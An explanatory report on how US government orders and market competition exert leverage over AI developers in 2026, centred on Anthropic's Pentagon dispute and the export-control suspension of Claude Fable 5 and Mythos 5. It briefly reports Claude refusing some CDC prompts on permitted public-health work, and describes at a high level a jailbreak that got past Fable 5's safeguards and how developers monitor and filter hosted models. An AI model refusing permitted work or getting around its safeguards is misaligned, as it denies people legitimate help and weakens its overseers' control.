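# Government pressure on AI developers compared with market competition: who holds power over deployed AI systems

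## Who controls an AI model after release

AI developers are companies that train and sell the most capable AI models. The three leading developers are American: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from military work, forced it to withdraw two models that the public was already using, and asked OpenAI to hold back a release. Developers also face pressure from the market, since customers can switch to a rival. Both kinds of pressure work through leverage, the ability to make refusing worse for another party than agreeing. Once a model is deployed, meaning that people or organisations outside the developer already use it, much of the leverage depends on who holds the model and whose machines it runs on.

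### Weights and hosted access

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, plus ordinary software that computes with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without anyone else's permission.

Most customers use AI models through hosted access, without holding a copy. The weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send questions and receive answers over a network. A developer that runs its own servers can close any or all accounts, switch to a new version overnight, record what people ask, and block particular requests with filters.

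A hosted model can quickly become unavailable to everyone who uses it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer. Nobody outside the company had a copy to use instead. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

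Hosting a model also lets the developer monitor how customers use it. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The company admitted that the requirement put it at a disadvantage with customers.

In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US military, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and sets a usage policy, the contract terms that say what a customer may not do. The effects of training are in the model's weights, so every copy has them. The live safeguards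 work only where someone runs them, and the usage policy relies on customers to keep their promise.

Government agencies that use the commercial version of a model face the same limits as other customers. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the general commercial model. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

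### When a cloud company does the hosting

Many organisations buy access to a model through a cloud company, chiefly Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The developer then gives up some direct control. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, each developer's models run in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, as Amazon explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* on AWS re:Post, its question-and-answer forum. Another answer on the forum quotes the technical documentation, which says that Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts owned by its Bedrock team, so the developer cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts.

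A developer can still negotiate access to customers' data when its model runs on another company's cloud. When Fable 5 launched in June, customers of Amazon's Bedrock service could use it only if they agreed to send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For every earlier model on the service, that data had stayed with Amazon. The arrangement has since ended, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now calls the data-sharing setting a legacy one. AWS says it does not pass customers' content to developers, although some developers still require that the content be open to human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks,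 but for most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that its filters flag.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June evidently reached the copies on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds too, since users of those clouds regained the model only after Anthropic had restored it to its own users.

Military customers can also have hosted access. OpenAI says that under its agreement with the Pentagon, its models run only in the cloud, it runs the safety filters itself with full discretion over them, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its limits are easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract, partly because the models do not run "at the edge", that is, on equipment in the field. This is technically plausible, since a company that operates the filters can block a request, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI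 would block one from the military.

### Weights handed to a customer

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to its chief executive in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was first partly because of Amazon, whose cloud had a route into classified work through a 2013 partnership with the intelligence agencies. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

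The dispute over who could control Claude Gov went to court. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic denied having any such power. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told an appeals court it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used its technology.

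By August the government had stopped contesting the point, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the following facts as undisputed. Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor. The deployed model is static, meaning it does not change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

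To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, whereas a maker of ordinary software could send out an update. The Pentagon decides whether and when to install the new model. Before installation, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the feedback.

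Anthropic's remaining control was its usage policy, which the court called a purely contractual limit. The military version was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If the Pentagon had broken either rule, Anthropic would have had no technical means of stopping it and no direct way of finding out.

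These findings come from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, not from an independent inspection. They are still strong evidence, because the government offered nothing to show that Anthropic could reach a model once it was in use. The government had its own access to the deployed models, was auditing them for malicious intrusions, and had good reason to contradict the company.

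Even when the Pentagon possesses a military AI system, it needs intellectual property rights from the supplier to modify it, with or without the supplier's help, as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains. The Pentagon published a guide to negotiating for such rights in August 2025, less than five months before its quarrel with Anthropic began.

The developer also keeps its influence over later versions of a model. A federal appeals court emphasised this in September. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny. The California court had given more weight to the Pentagon's control over installation. The two points are compatible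 because a customer can escape the developer's influence by refusing every new version, though its model will then become outdated.

### Openly published weights

Some developers put a model's weights online for anyone to download. After that, the developer cannot switch the model off or see what people do with it. The developer may attach a licence that forbids certain uses but has no technical means of enforcing it. Anyone with the skill can train the model further, including to stop it from refusing some requests.

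Small open models can run without a data centre. In November, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 27 billion weights, on a laptop. An order to the developer could stop it from offering further downloads but would not affect the copy already on that laptop. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which many users rent, so a cloud company can still refuse to run them or can monitor their use on its machines. Amazon exempts several of OpenAI's open models from the retention rule it applies to OpenAI's other models.

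### The government bodies and their legal tools

Several parts of the US government were involved in the events of 2026. President Donald Trump and his White House staff direct federal agencies, often through executive orders, written instructions with legal force inside the government. The Pentagon, under Secretary Pete Hegseth, buys AI for the armed forces. It is called the Department of War in documents from 2026 and the Department of Defense in statutes.

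The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign persons. These controls can apply inside the United States. The June order covered foreign nationals living there, including Anthropic employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The department can also use an is-informed letter to privately notify a single company that a specified activity now needs an export licence.

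A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from sensitive systems and related contracts. The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence.

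Government pressure can work without a binding order. Under de facto licensing, no law requires approval before release, but developers wait for it anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* applies the term to the United States since June 2026, although Trump's executive order of that month expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

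The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic had to bring two cases because the two designation statutes provide for different kinds of court review. One went to a federal trial court in California and the other directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the filings and dates in the D.C. Circuit case.

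A few procedural terms recur. A preliminary injunction blocks a government action while a trial court considers the case, and a stay suspends an action or ruling during review. Summary judgment decides a claim without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters. After a three-judge appeals panel rules, the losing side can ask for a rehearing en banc, meaning by the full court.

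### Main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in Pentagon AI contracts | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept those terms | Bot Mutiny |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses | Bot Mutiny |
| February 27 | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
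| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| March 9 | Anthropic goes to court in California and Washington | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| March 26 | The California court grants a preliminary injunction | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
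| June 2 | Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI models | Center for American Progress |
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an export control order | Anthropic |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request | Center for American Progress |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the export controls on both Claude models | The Hacker News |
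| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Bove |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Center for American Progress |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes a voluntary framework for new models and keeps it unpublished | Center for American Progress |
| August 27 | The California court sets aside the section 3252 designation | Bot Mutiny |
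| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 | Bot Mutiny |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing en banc | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |

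## How pressure from a competitor differs from pressure from a government

A competitor puts pressure on an AI developer by offering customers something they prefer. A government can forbid the developer to sell its product, even to customers who still want it, and most of the practical differences between the two kinds of pressure follow from this.

| | Pressure from a competitor | Pressure from a government |
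|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Rivals, through the choices of many customers | Officials with legal authority, or a government buyer |
| What the developer loses | Sales, usually a few customers at a time | Permission to sell, or a whole group of customers |
| How fast it works | Weeks to quarters | Hours to months |
| Whether a better product helps | Usually | Only if the complaint concerns the product and officials accept the fix |
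| Whether rivals face it too | Yes | Sometimes; an order can apply to one company |
| How it ends | The developer catches up, cuts its price or gives up the business | Officials relent, a court intervenes or the two sides agree |

### How market pressure works

Anthropic and OpenAI each lost ground to the other over a period of months in 2026. By August, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic's actual sales had risen from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to more than $11.5 billion in the second. No single customer or official decided that OpenAI should lose first place.

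During the third quarter, the pressure shifted to Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put its sales at $17.0 billion, citing the company's amended share prospectus. Sales grew about 48% from the second quarter, compared with more than 140% the quarter before.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown mainly on the products. People had disliked three recent versions of Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, while OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. The data-retention rule for Fable 5 had also caused trouble, and some observers thought business was simply slow in summer. This is one commentator's reading, and the June suspension may also have contributed, since customers got Fable 5 back only on the first day of the quarter.

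The slowdown was mild compared with a government order. Anthropic still sold nearly 50% more than in the previous three months. Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked the company down by only about 4% on the news, partly because they already knew about its difficulties.

Competitive pressure comes from customers acting separately. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, and that eight of the ten largest US companies used Claude. The company could lose several of these accounts and still have time to find out why. Competitive advantages also fade with little notice. In the same announcement, the company called Claude the only frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, available on all three of the largest cloud platforms. By May 28, Anthropic (2026) was calling it the first, which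 suggests that a rival's model had also become available on all three.

A developer can usually respond to a competitor with a better product. Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, publicly in May 2025. By February 2026 its run-rate revenue exceeded $2.5 billion, more than twice the figure at the start of the year. But growth on this scale is expensive. Rijo reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity.

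Competition is hardest on a developer that holds back alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow AI development on its own and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Competition can put pressure on a developer's safety measures even when no rival objects to them, because customers who dislike a data-retention rule, for example, can buy a model without one.

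### How government pressure works

Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models the day the Commerce Department's letter arrived. A rival with a much better model would have needed weeks or months to draw away as many users, and those who preferred Claude would have stayed.

Other government measures take longer. Seven weeks passed between Hegseth's order for "any lawful use" terms and the announcement that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The company could use that time to negotiate, prepare a lawsuit and reassure its customers, whereas it had only a few hours after the June letter.

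A better product helps in only some disputes with a government. The June order concerned jailbreaks, so Anthropic could work on its safeguards, but the Commerce Department still decided when to lift the controls. The Pentagon dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and no improvement in the model would have settled that.

The government can also choose its target. The June order covered two of Anthropic's models and left OpenAI and Google free to serve the customers Anthropic had to turn away. Two weeks later the government put pressure on OpenAI too, but only through a request about a new release.

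Some government pressure applies to a whole industry, such as California's SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect in 2026. Such a law can relieve market pressure, since a developer that takes a costly precaution no longer loses business to rivals that skip it. An order against one company has the opposite effect, because the company's rivals gain from its absence.

Developers can't easily predict how long government pressure will last. The June controls lasted 18 days, while the supply chain risk designation dated from late February and Anthropic was still fighting it in October. Officials decide when to lift an order, so the developer has to guess how long it must hold out. Under market pressure, a developer has at least some control over the timing, because it can release a new model sooner or cut its prices.

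### When it pays to yield

A simple condition describes when a developer that cares only about money should give in to a threat:

**p × L × T > C**

- p is the probability that the other side carries out the threat, from 0 to 1.
- L is the money the developer would lose each day.
- T is the number of days until someone reverses the measure.
- C is the cost of yielding, such as sales lost under the new terms or the expense of changing a product.

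The left side is the expected loss from refusing. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being carried out and would then cost the developer $10 million a day for 60 days. The expected loss is 0.5 × $10 million × 60, or $300 million. The developer should yield if yielding costs less than $300 million and refuse if it costs more. If the daily loss varies, the sum of the daily losses replaces L × T.

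Both sides can try to change these numbers. A government can raise p for its next threat by carrying out earlier ones, and can raise L by reaching more of the developer's customers. The developer can shorten T by persuading a court to suspend the measure, or reduce L by moving customers to a product that the measure does not cover. Once a measure is in force, p is 1 and T covers only the remaining days. Money already lost is excluded because yielding will not recover it.

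Dividing C by p × L gives the number of days for which refusing costs less than yielding, which is useful when nobody knows how long an order will last. If a developer would lose $10 million a day by refusing and $300 million by yielding, refusing costs less until day 30.

The condition fits market pressure less well. Rivals will almost certainly take customers if they can, so p is close to 1, while L may start small and grow for months. More importantly, no one can offer to end the competition in return for a concession. A developer yields to market pressure by cutting its price or copying a popular feature, and its rivals then respond. T depends largely on how good the developer's next product is.

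### Losing a contract and losing all sales

Two examples use revenue figures from Anthropic's announcements. Both are run rates, which a company typically calculates by multiplying its latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, this figure is well above what it earned over the past year and may be well below what it will earn in the next.

The first example is the loss of the Pentagon contract, which had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. A ceiling is the most that the customer may spend, so the contract was worth at most $100 million a year. In February Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion:

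$100 million ÷ $14 billion = about 0.7%

In the condition, L is about $274,000 a day and T is 730 days. Even if Anthropic had been certain to lose the contract (p = 1), it would have lost at most $200 million, about five days of sales at the February rate.

Accepting the Pentagon's terms could easily have cost more than that. If the terms had driven away customers who provided just 1% of revenue, Anthropic would have lost $140 million a year, or $280 million over the two years. On these figures, refusing made commercial sense even without a principled objection.

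The threat went beyond the contract, because the designation could also deter defence contractors from using Claude. That would raise L by an amount that outsiders could not easily estimate in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* reports that Anthropic's run rate still passed $19 billion within weeks. Strong demand for products such as Claude Code drove that growth, however, so the figure does not show that the dispute did no harm.

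The second example is a halt to all of Anthropic's sales. In its May announcement the company put its run rate at more than $47 billion:

$47 billion ÷ 365 = about $129 million a day

$129 million × 18 days = about $2.3 billion

The 18 days run from June 13 to June 30. As a check on the daily figure, reported second-quarter sales of $11.5 billion over 91 days average about $126 million a day. June sales were probably above that average because revenue was growing fast. At the $65 billion run rate reported in August, the same halt would have cost about $3.2 billion.

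Anthropic must have lost far less than any of these figures in June, because its other models stayed on sale. Fable 5 had also launched only that month, so few customers could have come to depend on it. If the two suspended models had already made up a tenth of sales, Anthropic would have lost around $230 million, minus whatever their users spent on other Claude models. That is close to the full value of the Pentagon contract.

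A total halt would still be a much greater threat, because it would cost Anthropic more in two days than the Pentagon contract could bring in over two years. Suppose that yielding would cost a developer $1 billion. A total halt would cost it that much in under eight days, while losing the contract would take ten years to do so, and the contract lasts only two.

The damage from a halt is less than the lost revenue if the halt also saves money, but a developer that has reserved its computing capacity in advance saves little. Anthropic had $895.4 billion in computing commitments by November, according to Rijo. Its cash reserves would have helped it absorb the loss, however. Mowshowitz put them at $131 billion in October, and a loss of $2.3 billion is less than 2% of that. A start-up with the same L and C but much less cash might go bankrupt before T ran out.

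### What the formula leaves out

Effects on reputation can increase or reduce a developer's losses from refusing a government demand. Anthropic's app reached the top of Apple's download charts during the Pentagon dispute, which The Decoder took as a sign of public support. Business customers may be more cautious and avoid a supplier that is fighting the government, even if they agree with the supplier. The loss of these customers can outlast the government's measure, so T does not fully capture it.

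Precedent matters because developers and governments will deal with each other again. A developer that drops a usage restriction for one agency can expect other agencies to ask for the same, which gives it a reason to refuse the first request. A government has a similar reason to persist, since giving way to one developer would encourage the next to refuse. Both sides may therefore hold out longer than the money in a single dispute would justify.

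Staff who object to what the company has agreed to can leave, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. The government can also pressure employees directly through their visas. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers, between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. A competitor can offer these people better jobs but cannot make them leave the country.

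Principle is the hardest of the four to measure, but Anthropic's legal form gives it some weight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. After the share sale, a company that the co-founders organised will hold 50.1% of stockholder votes on most matters. Outside investors who wanted Anthropic to accept a government's terms could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders.

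### How Anthropic described the risks to investors

Four days after the June order, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the problem was the government's ability to shut the company down. Anthropic was then preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. US law requires a company to describe the risks to its business before such a sale. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), these risks took up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26.

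Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals unless its AI began to speed up the development of better AI. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company also warned that rules it supports could limit its products or slow its growth relative to competitors.

The warnings about government were more specific, because much of what they described had already happened. Reuters saw a version of the prospectus before its publication, and Business Standard carried its report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In that version, Anthropic said it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the February order to federal agencies and the designation. It also warned that the government could again impose export restrictions like those of June.

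A court victory would end the official measure, but some of the daily losses in the yielding condition would continue. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation whatever the outcome. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic also warned that the government might single it out for enforcement that rivals in a similar position might not face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Possible forms included investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions. The company cited its public positions on AI regulation and safety as a reason, but it did not promise to change them and said it expected to remain politically active.

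These passages are weak evidence of how likely the risks are. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over undisclosed ones. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that such warnings are common, particularly among government contractors, and cites SpaceX's filing as another example.

The statements about past events deserve more weight, since a company can face legal liability for misstating facts to investors. In one such statement, which Lansing reproduced, Anthropic said that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" faced. If that is accurate, a developer can attract government pressure by being open about its models' faults, which gives it a commercial reason to publish less.

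### Where the two kinds of pressure overlap

One could object that pressure from competitors and pressure from governments overlap, because governments buy AI models and companies try to use governments against their rivals.

A government can behave like any other dissatisfied customer. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could have done the same. Trump's instruction to all federal agencies is harder to classify because each agency was a customer, but he decided for all of them, including any that were happy with Claude.

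Companies can also influence officials in many ways. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents out rival models, reportedly played a part in the events leading to the June suspension. Anthropic lobbies too. It opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own federal bill, which would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

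Anthropic told investors that the kind of rules it supports would apply to it and could slow its growth. This does not rule out a competitive motive, because a rule that burdens every developer can still help the one best prepared to comply.

The objection is right about motives and about who is involved, but the two kinds of pressure can still be distinguished by their method. Pressure is governmental when the law stops a willing customer from buying the model or threatens to punish it for buying, even if a rival asked for this. Otherwise the pressure works as it does in a market, even if the customer who left is the Pentagon. By this test, the Pentagon applied both kinds to Anthropic when it stopped buying Claude and used the designation to restrict what some of its contractors could use.

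The two pressures can also reinforce each other. When a government orders a developer to take a model off the market, the model's users try alternatives, and some may stay with a rival after the order ends, depending on how easily they can replace the original. Once the government allows sales again, the developer still has to win those customers back.

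## Export law and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers in the United States and abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Export law mainly concerns goods, software and know-how that leave the country, and many lawyers doubted that it covered someone typing a question to a model on a US company's server.

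### How an export control normally works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that a control can depend on where an item is going, who the buyer is, or what the buyer will do with it.

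Suppose a US company wants to sell an advanced chip to a customer in China. The company looks up the chip in the export regulations, finds that it needs a licence for that country, and applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications. If the company ships the chip without a licence, it risks civil and criminal penalties. The rule is public and binds everyone who sells that type of chip, so the company can find out what the rule requires before it signs a contract.

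The law also covers items after they leave the United States. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer.

The regulations treat sharing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) with a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is known as a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows controlled designs to a foreign engineer, it needs the same licence as if it had sent them to her country, because she could later go home and use what she learned. For this purpose, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

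### Letters to a single company

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to US exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. They typically restrict sales to particular Chinese buyers that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The government does not publish the letters but often follows them with a public rule.

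This method is useful in an emergency because officials can stop a sensitive shipment the same day and write a general rule later. It also involves fewer checks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. Competitors may not know that a letter exists.

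The June letter to Anthropic was far broader than the usual kind. It restricted every foreign person's access to two products that had not needed an export licence before.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

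US officials had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). If so, the government changed its mind within three days.

The new information came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. How their report reached the government is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When a member of Congress asked about this, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

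Some reports suggest that Amazon went to Anthropic first, according to Roytburg. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Together, these accounts suggest that officials turned to a binding order after informal pressure failed, but none includes a published record of the conversations.

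Amazon had a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. It had invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more, and Roytburg credited Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Amazon's motive is unclear. It may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found, but two analysts Roytburg interviewed were more cynical, pointing out that Amazon also competes with Anthropic in building models.

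Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. Its main instruction, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of this concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

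In principle, Americans in the United States could have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off as well because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location, but it can't distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. Many business customers also employ foreign nationals, as does Anthropic.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to build an identity check, at least for businesses willing to vouch for their employees. Much of the harm to American customers therefore came from the short deadline.

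The order arrived weeks after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its initial public offering. The company was still private, so it had no public share price to reflect investors' reaction. Its $965 billion valuation came from a funding round in May, before the suspension. Bove's figure of roughly $1 trillion on July 1 is probably that valuation rounded up, so it is not evidence of whether the order lowered the value of the shares.

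### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government did not publish its evidence. Judging by Lutnick's letter and the press reports, it argued that the models had dangerous hacking abilities and that a bypass could give those abilities to foreign military intelligence services.

Anthropic agreed that the abilities were dangerous. It described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown therefore thought the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis in the public record.

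The disagreement was over what the bypass had exposed. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

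Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks differ greatly in severity, from narrow ones that unlock something specific to universal ones that unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The company had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and said that Amazon's technique had only unblocked requests within that margin. It knew of no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the government's standard would halt almost all new releases if officials applied it to everyone.

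More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter on June 14. One of them, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak was to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. He added that defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so withdrawing them hurts both sides.

The tests on weaker models are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence about future bypasses. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. Officials had some reason to worry when researchers got past one of those safeguards within days of the launch.

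The government's own testers nevertheless seem to have thought well of the safeguards. Kessler said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide order.

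Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Two days after the order, Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by posting that events had proved him right to remove the company. But Amazon's report concerned an Anthropic model, and within two weeks officials had also asked OpenAI to limit a release. The dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic without being the reason they acted.

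### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff held talks with officials almost every day after the order. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove said more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

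The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials could check a list of organisations but not the general public. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to have access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

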